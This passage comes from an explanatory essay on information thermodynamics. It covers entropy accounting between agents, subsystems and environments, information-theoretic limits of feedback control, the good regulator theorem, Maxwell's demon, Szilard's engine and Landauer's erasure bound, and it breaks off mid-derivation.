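| H(Y), the subsystem | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| H(M), the agent's memory | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| I(M;Y) | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| H(M,Y) | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Here d and C₀ are both 2 bits, so the bound is zero. Y goes from four possible states to one, while M and the environment don't change. The starting states remain distinguishable because M still differs between them. The demon has lost the relation between M and Y. Its memory still holds a number from 1 to 4, but that number now records where Y used to be and doesn't help predict where Y is.

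The arrows cover only the four matching pairs. To see what happens when the demon is wrong, we need a law for all sixteen pairs. A simple one turns Y back by M − 1 places around the cycle 1, 2, 3, 4. This takes M2 Y2 to M2 Y1, as required, and M2 Y1 to M2 Y4. If M is unrelated to Y, all sixteen pairs are equally likely before and after, so Y keeps its 2 bits of entropy even though the mechanism is the same.

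If M carries only partial information about Y, the operation removes only part of Y's entropy. Suppose M matches Y with probability 3/4 and is otherwise equally likely to show any of the three wrong states. Then I(M;Y) is 0.79 bits. After the same operation, Y is in state 1 with probability 3/4 and in each of the others with probability 1/12, so its entropy has also fallen by 0.79 bits, from 2 to 1.21. This agrees with Ebtekar and Hutter's general result that if control reversibly uses up all the mutual information, the subsystem loses exactly that much entropy.

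An agent can have this kind of knowledge without examining the subsystem. Someone who scrambles a Rubik's Cube by following a random list of moves can solve it blindfolded by undoing the moves from memory. This removes the cube's entropy but not the list's. The two were correlated because the list determined the cube's state.

When the demon's four arrows run backwards, Y starts in state 1 and ends up matching M, so Y becomes a record of M. *Role of Mutual Information in Entropy Production under Information Exchanges* (Sagawa and Ueda, 2013) describes this as a general duality in which reversing time and exchanging the roles of system and memory turns control into measurement. This explains why the paper's lower bounds on entropy change for measurement and control have the same size and opposite signs, if the parts are uncorrelated before the measurement and after the control.

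If S and the agent are correlated enough, the agent's entropy can fall too. Suppose S consists of two tossed coins, a and b, and the agent's memory holds a copy of both. The agent uses its copy of b to clear the second coin in S, then uses the first coin in S to clear its own copy of a. S now holds only a and the agent holds only b, so the entropy of each has fallen from 2 bits to 1, while their joint entropy has stayed at 2 bits. *Trade-off Between Work and Correlations in Quantum Thermodynamics* (2018) discusses quantum systems where both local entropies fall this way and describes the effect as a reversal of the thermodynamic arrow of time.

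Quantum correlations can allow larger entropy reductions than classical ones. Two maximally entangled particles, each with two states, have 1 bit of entropy each but a joint entropy of zero, so C₀ is 2 bits. A reversible operation on the pair can bring each particle's entropy to zero. This is impossible with classical coins, because their joint entropy is at least as large as the entropy of either coin.

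### When entropy need not rise elsewhere

The statement that entropy must rise elsewhere therefore assumes that a system and its surroundings start out uncorrelated. Thermodynamics usually makes this assumption, as Bera, Riera and colleagues (2016) point out in *Generalized Laws of Thermodynamics in the Presence of Correlations*. If the two are correlated, heat can flow by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. They don't consider this a real exception to the second law because, in their account, the process consumes the correlations as a resource, much as an ordinary refrigerator consumes electricity. *Trade-off Between Work and Correlations in Quantum Thermodynamics* traces the premise to Boltzmann's assumption of molecular chaos, under which particles about to collide are uncorrelated.

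The assumption explains how the sum of the parts' entropies can grow while the entropy of the whole stays constant. If C₀ is zero, C can only rise or stay at zero, so the sum can never fall below its starting value. *Entropy production as correlation between system and reservoir* (Esposito, Lindenberg and Van den Broeck, 2009) develops this into an exact account of a system that starts uncorrelated with reservoirs in equilibrium. Entropy production there measures how far the joint state is from one with no correlations and undisturbed reservoirs. Adding the entropy changes of the system and reservoirs makes total entropy appear to rise because the sum leaves out the negative contribution of the correlations.

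They tested the account on a simulated quantum spin coupled to a reservoir with N energy levels. When N was small, the entropy production oscillated and sometimes returned almost to zero, because the correlations between spin and reservoir also disappeared. As N grew, the entropy production approached the steady rise predicted by standard theory. They expect the correlations in a large reservoir to spread over so many particles that nobody could retrieve them in practice. The identity counts these dispersed correlations the same way as those an agent can use, so C₀ is an upper limit on what knowledge can save, and an agent may be unable to reach it.

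Useful correlations can also be lost before they are used. Suppose the crew has recorded the state of the toy house and then a storm rearranges the parts at random. The house and the memory still have 3 bits of entropy each, but they are now independent, so their joint entropy has risen from 3 bits to 6. The crew has lost 3 bits of mutual information without narrowing anything. Ebtekar and Hutter count such a loss as entropy production. At the level of microstates, the correlations still exist, but the storm and its surroundings now carry them, where the crew cannot access them.

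Even when using existing knowledge doesn't raise entropy elsewhere, acquiring it may have done so earlier. This is true of the demon with memory M if M started blank and then copied Y. Over the whole period, Y's entropy falls from 2 bits to 0 and M's rises from 0 to 2, so the usual rule holds. Sagawa and Ueda prove a version that includes heat baths. If a system and a memory start uncorrelated, the average entropy lost by the system and its baths during control cannot exceed what the memory and its baths gained during measurement.

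Ebtekar and Hutter add that mutual information cannot grow between systems that don't interact, and that any mutual information in the present comes from a common cause in the past. Riechers and Gu compare a correlated start to "catching a Maxwellian demon mid act". An account that starts early enough therefore includes the process that created the knowledge. But an agent deciding what to do now already has the knowledge, so C₀ is the relevant quantity for its next action.

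In *Extending the laws of thermodynamics for autonomous, arbitrary quantum systems*, Elouard and Lombard Latune (2022) derive a second law for any number of quantum systems that start uncorrelated. They conclude that if a group of systems violates this law, either the systems were correlated at the start or they didn't evolve as an isolated whole, perhaps because of outside noise. Likewise, if the separate entropies of site, crew and surroundings add up to less at the end than at the start, the three were initially correlated or the account leaves something out.

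### Are the three routes exhaustive and distinct?

Rearranging the identity gives

d = ΔH(A) + ΔH(E) + (C₀ − C₁),

where C₁ is the total correlation at the end. If d is positive, at least one of the three terms on the right must be positive. Either the agent's entropy rises, the environment's entropy rises, or the total correlation falls. There is no fourth possibility for an isolated whole that has exactly these three parts. Coarse-graining doesn't add one, since any entropy production σ is subtracted from the right-hand side.

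The last term is broader than the mutual information between agent and subsystem, though. Daniel C assumes for simplicity that the environment is independent of the other two parts. Suppose instead that a house has one part, equally likely to be in place or missing, and that the crew has a single memory coin. The coin records whether it rained yesterday, which had even odds, and a nearby weather station holds the same record. The crew knows nothing about the house. S, A and E start with 1 bit each. The crew can compare its coin with the station's record, clear the coin, and then swap the blank coin's state with that of the house. Using up the duplicate weather record this way reduces the entropy of S to 0, while A and E still have 1 bit each.

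Correlations can be useful even when no two parts share any information. Suppose the agent and the environment each hold a fairly tossed coin, and the part of the house is in place exactly when the coins match. Neither coin alone gives any information about the house, but together they determine its state. C₀ is 1 bit, and an agent that can use both coins can narrow the house without changing either coin. So the list is complete only if "using up mutual information" includes every kind of correlation among the three parts.

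The routes can be combined. Suppose the crew already knows the state of one part of the three-part house and has one blank memory coin and access to one blank coin in the environment. It can use its knowledge to reset the first part and swap the states of the other two into the blank coins. H(S) falls from 3 bits to 0, H(A) rises from 1 to 2, H(E) rises from 0 to 1, and C falls from 1 to 0. The changes in H(A), H(E) and C each account for one of the 3 bits removed from H(S).

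The classification also depends on when the account starts and ends. Daniel C notes that the demon's absorption of entropy can be divided into two steps, copying and then using the copy, and that the second step is a use of mutual information. An account that starts after the copying therefore includes only the fall in mutual information. If the crew later swaps its full memory for blank coins in the environment, then over the whole job entropy is expelled into the environment, and the memory only stores it temporarily.

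Boundaries matter just as much. The next table shows the two small examples with the same states and arrows but different boundaries.

| Example | Where the boundary lies | What the account shows |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X is air, part of the environment | H(S) falls by 2 bits, H(E) rises by 2 |
| X and Y | X is a notebook, part of the agent | H(S) falls by 2 bits, H(A) rises by 2 |
| M and Y | M is the agent's memory | H(S) and I(A;S) both fall by 2 bits |
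| M and Y | M is a drawing on the site wall, part of the environment | H(S) and I(E;S) both fall by 2 bits |
| M and Y | M and Y together are the subsystem | H(S) stays at 2 bits, so there is no narrowing |

Counting the notebook as part of the environment instead of the agent turns absorption into expulsion, without any physical change. The last row corresponds to a step Bera and colleagues use to reconcile their laws with ordinary thermodynamics. They treat a system and the part of its surroundings correlated with it as one larger system, which is uncorrelated with everything else. Riechers and Gu also allow arbitrary boundaries, and treat entropy production as dependent on which boundaries are chosen.

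The amount of narrowing, d, depends on where S ends but not on how the rest is divided between agent and environment. We can remove that division by treating everything outside S as a single part, with joint entropy H(A,E). The identity for two parts then gives

ΔH(A,E) ≥ d − I₀,

where I₀ is the mutual information between S and everything outside it at the start. In the example of the duplicate weather record, I₀ is zero, and the joint entropy of crew and weather station indeed rises from 1 bit to 2, although neither has gained any entropy separately. With the well-informed demon, I₀ is 2 bits, and the entropy outside Y doesn't rise even when counted jointly. Only information about the subsystem itself can lower this bound, whether it is in the agent's memory, on a drawing on the wall, or divided between the two.

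## How much measurement can help a controller

An agent that knows nothing about the subsystem can measure it before acting. Control that depends on such a measurement is called closed-loop. Open-loop control ignores the subsystem's current state, as a hand brake does. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) proved that each bit of information a controller gathers about the subsystem adds at most one bit to the entropy reduction that open-loop control can achieve.

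### The theorem and its proof

Let S be the subsystem's state before the action and S′ its state afterwards. The controller's state, A, determines which action it takes, and each action turns S into S′ with fixed probabilities. An action may merge states of the subsystem if, like friction, it moves entropy into the environment. Let D be the largest drop in entropy that any single action can produce, starting from any probability distribution over S whatsoever. Then

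H(S) − H(S′) ≤ D + I(A;S).

For the proof, write H(S|A) for the uncertainty about S that remains once A is known, so that I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A). Suppose the measurement leaves the controller in state a. The distribution of S given a is one of the distributions that D covers, so the action lowers its entropy by at most D. Averaging over all the controller's states gives

H(S′|A) ≥ H(S|A) − D.

On average, knowing A doesn't increase uncertainty about S′, so H(S′) ≥ H(S′|A). Therefore H(S′) ≥ H(S|A) − D, and subtracting both sides from H(S) gives the theorem.

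This proof comes from a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Their original proof used the conservation of joint entropy, as the accounting identity does. The original paper described D only as the maximum decrease that open-loop control can achieve, which could easily mean the maximum from the subsystem's actual starting distribution. The theorem would be false under that reading. The longer paper specifies a maximum over all starting distributions.

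For example, suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, which gives 2 bits of entropy. One lever tips box 2 into box 1 and leaves boxes 3 and 4 alone. Another tips boxes 3 and 4 into box 1 and moves the contents of boxes 1 and 2 to boxes 3 and 4. Pulling either lever blindly leaves probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, or 1.5 bits, so the best open-loop reduction from this start is 0.5 bits. Choosing a lever at random doesn't help, because Touchette and Lloyd prove that some fixed action always does at least as well as a random mixture. Now suppose the controller learns whether the ball is in the first two boxes or the last two, and pulls the lever that empties that pair into box 1. It gathers 1 bit and removes 2, which is more than the sum of the 0.5 bits it could remove blindly and the 1 bit it gathered. Once the measurement has narrowed the possibilities to two boxes, the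 right lever merges them and removes 1 bit. D is therefore 1 bit, and the theorem holds with equality.

The reduction splits exactly into three terms:

H(S) − H(S′) = [H(S|A) − H(S′|A)] + I(A;S) − I(A;S′).

A controller can fall short of the limit for two reasons. Its actions may remove less than D from the distributions that the measurement leaves, or its record may still carry information about the subsystem after the controller acts.

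### Flipping a bit

Touchette and Lloyd's main example is a controlled-NOT gate. The subsystem is one bit, which the controller can leave alone or flip. Each action is one-to-one, so neither can lower the entropy of any distribution, and D is zero. Choosing between the actions at random can raise the entropy. If the bit is 1 with probability 0.2, its entropy is 0.72 bits, and flipping it with probability 0.5 raises this to 1 bit.

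If the controller first copies the bit, it can leave a 0 alone and flip a 1, so the bit always ends at 0. If the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, the controller gathers 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy, which is the most the theorem allows.

Now suppose the sensor is wrong one time in ten. The bit ends at 1 exactly when the sensor errs, so its final entropy is 0.469 bits. If the bit is initially fair, the controller gathers 0.531 bits of information and removes the same amount of entropy. If the bit is initially 1 with probability 0.2, the controller gathers 0.358 bits but removes only 0.253. The other 0.105 bits are mutual information that remains after the action. Because 1s are rare, many flips are responses to false alarms. The bit ends at 1 after 31 per cent of flips but after only 3 per cent of decisions not to flip, so the controller's record still helps to predict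 the bit. If the bit is initially 1 with probability 0.05, following this sensor raises the entropy from 0.29 bits to 0.47.

A controller that moves an object by the distance its sensor reports can waste information in the same way. Suppose the object's position relative to the target and the sensor's error are normally distributed with the same variance. The reading carries half a bit of information about the position. Subtracting the full reading leaves the sensor error, which is as widely spread as the original position, so the entropy doesn't fall. Touchette and Lloyd show that the controller should subtract only a fraction P/(P + N) of the reading, where P is the variance of the position and N that of the error. Here the fraction is one half, and the correction lowers the entropy by the full half bit.

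### Stabilizing a chaotic map

In some systems every available action raises the entropy. D is then negative, and the controller needs information merely to keep the entropy from rising. Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with the logistic map,

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ),

which for suitable values of r moves a number chaotically between 0 and 1. The map has a fixed point at (r − 1)/r, where x would stay forever, but any small deviation from it grows. On average, one step stretches a small interval of possible states by a factor e^λ, where λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. This adds λ nats of entropy. (A nat is the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats.) With D = −λ, the theorem allows the entropy to stay constant only if

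I(A;S) ≥ λ.

At r = 3.7825, λ is 0.409 nats, so the controller must gather at least 0.59 bits per step. This requirement also limits precision. If the sensor reports only which cell of width w contains the state, the controller cannot confine the state to an interval narrower than e^λ w, or about 1.5w. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a standard method of chaos control that makes small changes to r whenever the state comes near the fixed point. They followed about ten thousand trajectories for each of four targets. The controlled region was slightly wider than the limit with a sensor of this kind, and much wider with normally distributed sensor noise.

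The result depends on which starting distributions D covers. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, D would be positive because the logistic map merges states, sending x and 1 − x to the same value. The argument works only for distributions close to the target, where the map stretches every interval. The Lyapunov exponent is a long-run average, but right at the fixed point the map stretches distances by a factor of r − 2, or about 1.78, which would raise the requirement to 0.83 bits per step.

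### Why measurements don't simply add up

A controller that keeps running takes many measurements, which may repeat much of the same information. Cao and Feito (2008), in *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems*, show how to count only what is new. Let Sₖ be the subsystem's state at step k and Aₖ the action that the controller then chooses. The entropy reduction due to information at that step is

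I(Aₖ; Sₖ | A₁, …, Aₖ₋₁),

the mutual information between the present action and the present state for someone who already knows all the earlier actions. The total reduction due to information is the sum of these terms.

Suppose a sensor reads an unchanging fair bit twice, with an independent 10 per cent chance of error each time. Each reading alone carries 0.53 bits of information about the bit, but the second adds only 0.21 bits to the first, so together they carry 0.74 bits. Simply adding the two separate values would give 1.06 bits, which is more than the bit's entire entropy. Two records can also carry more together than the sum of what each carries alone, because two actions may determine the bit only jointly, as the two matching coins did for the part of the house.

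If the state and the earlier actions fully determine each new action, the total reduction equals the entropy of the whole sequence of actions. Predictable actions therefore contribute little. In Cao and Feito's example, a particle hops along a row of sites against a steady force, and the controller raises a barrier behind it each time it passes the next barrier position. There are five sites between barriers, and the particle gains energy kT against the force per barrier. If the controller waits long enough between measurements for the particle to reach equilibrium, each measurement supplies 0.66 nats. If it measures after every hop, it raises a barrier only about once in 45 measurements, and the average measurement cannot supply more than 0.11 nats.

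Cao and Feito's *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) treats repeated control as a series of separate operations only when the system has lost all memory of one action by the next measurement. Continuous control never meets this condition. Touchette and Lloyd point out that dividing I(A;S) by the time between measurements doesn't give a meaningful rate, because the quotient grows without limit as that time shrinks. Their continuous version of the theorem therefore also counts only information that is new given the control history.

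### Holding a noisy system steady

Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, ask how much new information a controller needs to keep a noisy system in a steady state. Individual systems still fluctuate in such a state, but the probability distribution stays the same. If control suddenly stopped, the system's own passive dynamics would start to change that distribution. Their theorem is

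İ ≥ Ṡₚ,

where İ is the rate at which new information flows from the system into the control actions, and Ṡₚ is the rate at which entropy would begin to rise without control.

The derivation divides a short interval into a control move followed by a passive move. In a steady state the two changes in entropy cancel, so control must remove as much entropy as the passive dynamics adds. The control move adds some amount to the state, which only shifts the distribution for anyone who knows that amount, so the move cannot reduce entropy without information about the state. The record of earlier actions may also carry such information, but control cannot use it for a net gain. The amount of this information is the same at the end of each interval as at the start, and the passive move can only reduce it, so the control move must replace whatever is lost.

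The theorem assumes Markovian passive dynamics and covers keeping a state rather than reaching one. It therefore applies to a crew that keeps a finished house in repair, while the Touchette–Lloyd theorem applies to a crew that is still building one.

The simplest example is a bit that noise flips at rate γ, which a controller tries to keep at 0. Let ρ be the steady probability of 0. Without control, ρ would fall at the rate γρ − γ(1 − ρ) = γ(2ρ − 1). A small fall in ρ raises the entropy by ln[ρ/(1 − ρ)] times the size of the fall. Multiplying the two gives

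İ ≥ γ(2ρ − 1) ln[ρ/(1 − ρ)].

With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.7, the minimum is 0.4 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.34 nats, or about half a bit, per unit time.

The controller chooses how often to flip a 1 and how often to flip a 0. To hold ρ at 0.7 with the fewest nats per unit time, it flips a 1 at rate 2.33 and a 0, which is already correct, at rate 0.43. Flipping only 1s, at rate 1.33, would also hold ρ at 0.7, but this requires about 0.46 nats per unit time, over a third more than the minimum.

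The mistakes reduce the information the controller needs because they make the control record less revealing. If the controller flips only 1s, every flip shows that the bit has just become 0. The record then predicts the bit better than the target of 0.7 requires, and noise soon destroys the extra information. With the best controller, a bit that has just been flipped is 0 with probability exactly 0.7, the same as at any other time. During a pause between flips, the lack of a flip suggests that the bit is 0, but an unseen noise flip becomes more likely as time passes. These two effects cancel, so the control record never contains information about the current bit for noise to destroy.

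| Target probability of 0 | Minimum information, nats per unit time | Best rate of flipping a 1 | Best rate of flipping a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 2.33 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 4.50 | 99 | 0.01 |

The table again takes γ = 1. As the target approaches certainty, the information rate grows without limit and the best controller makes fewer and fewer mistakes. This controller reverses the noise probabilistically. Given the present state, it picks an earlier state from which the noise could have moved the system, with the appropriate probability, and moves the system back there. Leighton and colleagues prove that this strategy attains the minimum whenever the passive moves have the same probabilities in every state.

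### When the bound is out of reach

If the passive dynamics depends on the state, the minimum may be unattainable. Leighton and colleagues consider a particle in a trap that pulls it toward the centre while thermal noise pushes it around. In units where its variance without control is 1, holding the variance at s requires an information rate of at least 1/s − 1. For s = 0.2 this is 4 nats per unit time. The best controller attains this rate, while reversing the noise requires 4.03 nats per unit time. For s = 5 the formula gives −0.8, but an information rate can't be negative. The true minimum is zero because the controller can widen the distribution by shaking the particle at random.

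The older data-rate theorem applies to unstable linear systems, whose deviations grow exponentially in some directions. To stabilize such a system, a controller needs information at a rate of at least the sum of those growth rates. For a particle balanced on top of a rounded hill, with deviations growing at rate 1 in both horizontal directions, the minimum is 2 nats per unit time. For a particle at a stable point, the minimum is zero, however precisely the controller must hold it. The new bound adds the information needed to counteract noise, and this amount increases with the required precision.

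Leighton and colleagues also apply their bound to microbes that swim toward food. Their model microbe swims at constant speed in two dimensions while random disturbances turn its heading, with a rotational diffusion coefficient Dᵣ. At low information rates İ, its average speed up the food gradient is at most √(İ/2Dᵣ) times its swimming speed. An information rate of 0.02Dᵣ allows it to climb at up to a tenth of its swimming speed, and doubling that limit requires four times the information rate. Cao and Feito's 2012 review describes a similar square-root limit on how much feedback can speed up particles in a flashing ratchet, a device that switches a periodic potential on and off.

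A microbe that could sense its full heading and steer freely would reach the bound. Real bacteria usually sense how quickly the concentration changes as they swim, which doesn't tell them whether they are veering left or right. *E. coli* swims straight and then tumbles into a random new direction. In the model, this strategy is much slower than the best one at the same information rate. Other bacteria, including *Vibrio cholerae*, reverse direction instead. Leighton and colleagues prove that reversing at the right moments reaches the bound in the limit of low information, even with the restricted sensing and no memory. Since estimates put the information rate in bacterial chemotaxis at about 0.01 bits per second, they consider it plausible that these species evolved the best available strategy. But the proof concerns a simplified swimmer and doesn't establish why the behaviour evolved.

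Their last example is an information engine, a tiny bead in a laser trap that a controller raises against gravity. The controller moves the trap only in ways that do no work on the bead on average, so the energy must come from the heat of the surrounding water. The second law requires at least one nat of information for each kT of heat extracted. The new bound is stricter:

q + τ(q/δ)² ≤ İ/(1 + τİ),

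where q is the heat extracted per unit time in units of kT, τ is the time the bead takes to settle in the trap, and δ is its scaled weight. With δ = 0.8, as in the experiment that they model, an information rate of 1 nat per settling time allows at most 0.33 kT of heat in that time. Ten nats allow 0.51 kT, and no amount of information allows more than 0.54. Near this ceiling, the controller needs ever more information for ever smaller gains. In simulations the controller from the experiment did considerably worse than the bound allows, partly because it could move the trap only by reflecting it about the bead's position. Reversing the noise came close to the bound.

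### Does a good controller need a model?

Older results from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication, also concern what a controller must have in order to narrow outcomes. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety considers a disturbance S, a response R and an outcome Z that depends on both. It assumes that under any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Anyone who knows R and Z can then work out S, so H(S) ≤ H(R,Z) ≤ H(R) + H(Z), and therefore

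H(Z) ≥ H(S) − H(R).

A controller with only four responses can remove at most 2 bits. If the toy house's eight states are equally likely and every response is one-to-one, at least 1 bit must remain.

Ashby's assumption corresponds to D = 0 in the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, which then gives H(Z) ≥ H(S) − I(R;S). This is at least as strict as Ashby's bound, which subtracts H(R) instead, because I(R;S) can't exceed H(R). A controller that chooses uniformly at random among eight responses has 3 bits of variety but no information about the house, so it removes no entropy.

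*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves a more ambitious result, the good regulator theorem. It drops the assumption about fixed responses and lets Z be any function of R and S. The regulator can respond to S itself, and it is optimal if H(Z) is as low as possible. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes answers a state s with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from one response to the other would make the two outcomes' probabilities more unequal and so lower H(Z), which means the regulator was not optimal. All the responses that an optimal regulator uses for s must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them without changing H(Z). The simplest optimal regulator assigns a single response to each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model. They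 concede that a needlessly complicated regulator can be just as good without being a model.

But a mapping may assign the same response to every state. If the available responses include a bulldozer that leaves the toy house in state 000 whatever its initial state, the simplest optimal regulator always sends the bulldozer. H(Z) is then zero and the regulator counts as a model, although its action carries no information about the house. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that this definition of a model is so permissive that the theorem gives no evidence that agents need internal models. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* presents the theorem as a stronger law of requisite variety, under which a regulator needs a representation of the system as well as enough responses. A regulator that always sends the bulldozer meets this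 requirement only if a constant response counts as a representation.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to regulators that see only part of the system and to outcomes that are partly random. The simplest optimal regulator then responds the same way to any two observations that imply the same probabilities for the system's states. It behaves as if it computed those probabilities and discarded everything else. This describes the regulator's behaviour, not its internal structure, which could be just a lookup table.

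A reader of the essay objects that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything, and that low entropy doesn't require the temperature to be right. The author replies that narrowing is often necessary for reaching a goal, though not sufficient. A thermostat that produced every temperature from −25°C to 75°C equally often would average 25°C and still be useless. Conant and Ashby argue that regulators that react to errors, as a thermostat does, always leave some variation, because an error must occur before they can respond. They contrast this with a cow in a blast of freezing air, whose skin senses the cold so early that its body temperature rises without falling first.

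By the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, a controller needs information about the subsystem only if it must remove more than D bits of entropy. Even then, a simple correlation may be enough, such as the copied bit in the controlled-NOT example. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial-life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment, even if no one can find a model inside it.

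## Maxwell's demon and the energy price of a bit

A controller that measures a subsystem and acts on the result stores a record in its memory. It has to erase that record to make room for the next measurement, and the record's entropy must then move elsewhere, usually into the surroundings as heat. At room temperature, this heat is at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Physicists arrived at this figure while trying to explain why even a very well-informed controller could not run an engine on the heat of its surroundings alone.

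James Clerk Maxwell imagined such a controller in 1867. His original demon sorts the molecules by speed instead of gathering them all on one side. One half of the box heats up, the other half cools, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. Robertson (2021) explains in *The demons haunting thermodynamics* that Maxwell thought the only obstacle was practical, because we can't handle single molecules, though perhaps only for now. But the second law forbids any engine that runs in cycles and does nothing except turn heat from a single source into work. Either the demon breaks the law, or some part of its operation requires at least as much work as it gains.

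### Szilard's one-molecule engine

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule. As Earman and Norton (1998) recount in *Exorcist XIV*, his proposal grew out of earlier efforts to limit the violations of the second law that thermal fluctuations had brought to light. The molecule moves about in a box of volume V, whose walls are in contact with a heat bath, a large body at temperature T. One cycle of the engine goes as follows:

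1. The demon slides a thin partition into the middle of the box. The molecule is now in the left half or the right half, with equal probability.
2. The demon finds out which half and records L or R in a memory that was blank.
3. It connects a weight to the partition, so that the partition becomes a piston and the weight rises when the piston moves into the empty half.
4. The molecule strikes the piston again and again and pushes it to the end of the box. Each push costs the molecule some energy, which the warm walls replace.
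5. The demon removes the piston, and the molecule once more has the whole box to itself.

A gas of one molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v. If the piston moves slowly, the work done on the weight is therefore

W = ∫ (kT/v) dv from V/2 to V = kT ln 2.

All of this energy comes from the bath, whose entropy falls by k ln 2, or one bit. The gas is back in its original condition and the weight is higher. The only other change is that the memory now contains an L or an R.

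| Stage | H(molecule's half) | H(memory) | Mutual information | Change in the bath's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition in place | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| After measurement | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| After expansion | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | −1 bit |
| After resetting the memory | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In every row, the three entropies minus the mutual information equal 1 bit, as they must if the whole system evolves reversibly. The demon resembles the crew that copied the toy house's state and used the copy to finish building, except that the demon removes entropy from the bath. *Quantum Information Theory* notes that after the expansion, the record is uncorrelated with the molecule's position. The demon therefore can't use the molecule to clear the record.

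### The Landauer bound

The last row of the table returns a bit of entropy to the bath. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that this step must release a minimum amount of heat. Suppose the memory contains L or R with equal probability and is uncorrelated with a bath in equilibrium at temperature T. Resetting the memory lowers its entropy by k ln 2, so by the accounting identity, the bath's entropy must rise by at least as much.

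It remains to turn the bath's entropy into heat. An equilibrium distribution has the highest entropy possible for its average energy. For a body in equilibrium at temperature T, this maximum rises by 1/T for the first joule added and by less as the body warms up. If the bath absorbs an average heat Q, its entropy can therefore rise by at most Q/T. Putting the two steps together,

Q ≥ T ΔS(bath) ≥ kT ln 2.

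At 300 K, kT ln 2 is 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.6931, or 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J. Szilard's engine gains kT ln 2 of work per cycle but needs at least that much to reset its memory, so at best its net output is zero.

At this bound, clearing a one-terabyte drive full of random data would release only 23 billionths of a joule. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) puts the lowest energy of a switching operation in the computers of the time at about 1,000 kT, over 1,400 times the bound.

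If L and R are not equally likely, the minimum is kT ln 2 times the memory's entropy in bits. Whether resetting a bit whose value somebody knows takes any work depends on the procedure, as Bennett (2011) explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*. A typical device resets a bit by removing the barrier between two positions and then pushing whatever is there into one of them. If the bit was certainly in the left position, removing the barrier suddenly gives it twice as much room and it does no work in return, like a gas leaking into an empty chamber. The device then does kT ln 2 of work to compress it again, and the whole process produces new entropy. If the bit is random, the same procedure only moves entropy from the memory to the bath, and a slow enough device could undo it.

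An agent with a matching copy of the bit can avoid this waste by clearing the bit reversibly, as the well-informed demon cleared Y. Bennett also points out that the entropy of a random bit doesn't have to leave as heat. The crew, for example, moved entropy out of its full memory by swapping it for blank coins in the environment.

### Measurement or erasure?

*Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation* contrasts Landauer's principle with Szilard's earlier one. Szilard's principle holds that learning which of n equally likely states a system is in adds at least k ln n of entropy to the environment. Under Landauer's principle, the state can be learned without adding entropy, but erasing that information from memory adds at least k ln n.

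Szilard's paper is unclear about which step of the demon's cycle increases entropy. Bennett notes that most of it seems to attribute the increase to acquiring information, but the detailed mathematics near the end shows entropy rising when the memory resets. Szilard probably cared more about showing that entropy increases somewhere in the cycle than about identifying the step. In 1951 Léon Brillouin explicitly argued that the step was measurement, because the demon must use light to see the molecule and the photon takes more energy than the demon can gain.

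Bennett objected that this shows only how much one method of measuring dissipates. Copying the molecule's side into a blank memory merges no states, so reversibility sets no minimum dissipation for that step, only for resetting the memory. Bennett and others have described mechanisms that could make such a record with arbitrarily little dissipation.

In an engine proposed by Dennis Gabor, a beam of light triggers a trap that catches a molecule at one end of a long cylinder. The molecule then expands to X times its original volume and does kT ln X of work, which for a long enough cylinder exceeds the energy E that the trap used. Gabor thought the energy needed to recreate the light prevented a net gain. Bennett instead explains the failure without assuming that information requires energy, using an argument that Richard Feynman applied to a ratchet. A trap that gives off energy E when it closes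 has a probability of e^(−E/kT) of running backwards. If E is less than kT ln X, the trap lets molecules escape so often that the engine runs in reverse. If E is greater, the engine runs forwards but doesn't recover the energy the trap used.

The 2026 survey *Maxwell's Demon* also finds that neither Szilard nor Brillouin gave a sound, universal argument that measurement defeats the demon, though it treats Landauer's principle as disputed too. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) still defends the older view.

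The dispute is only about wording as far as the second law is concerned. The memory gains a bit of entropy at one stage and gives it up at another, and the total is the same whichever stage is said to account for it. But work and heat flow at definite times, so how much work each stage requires is a physical question, and the answer depends on how the memory is built.

### What is fixed and what depends on the memory

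Sagawa and Ueda (2008) derived separate limits for the two stages in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*. Let H be the entropy of the record and I its mutual information with the measured system, both in nats. Let ΔF be the average rise in the memory's free energy when it goes from its standard state to a state that holds a record. (Free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy. It sets the most work a system can supply at a constant temperature.) Then the average work needed at each stage satisfies

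W(measure) ≥ ΔF − kT(H − I),

W(erase) ≥ kT H − ΔF.

Adding the two removes both H and ΔF:

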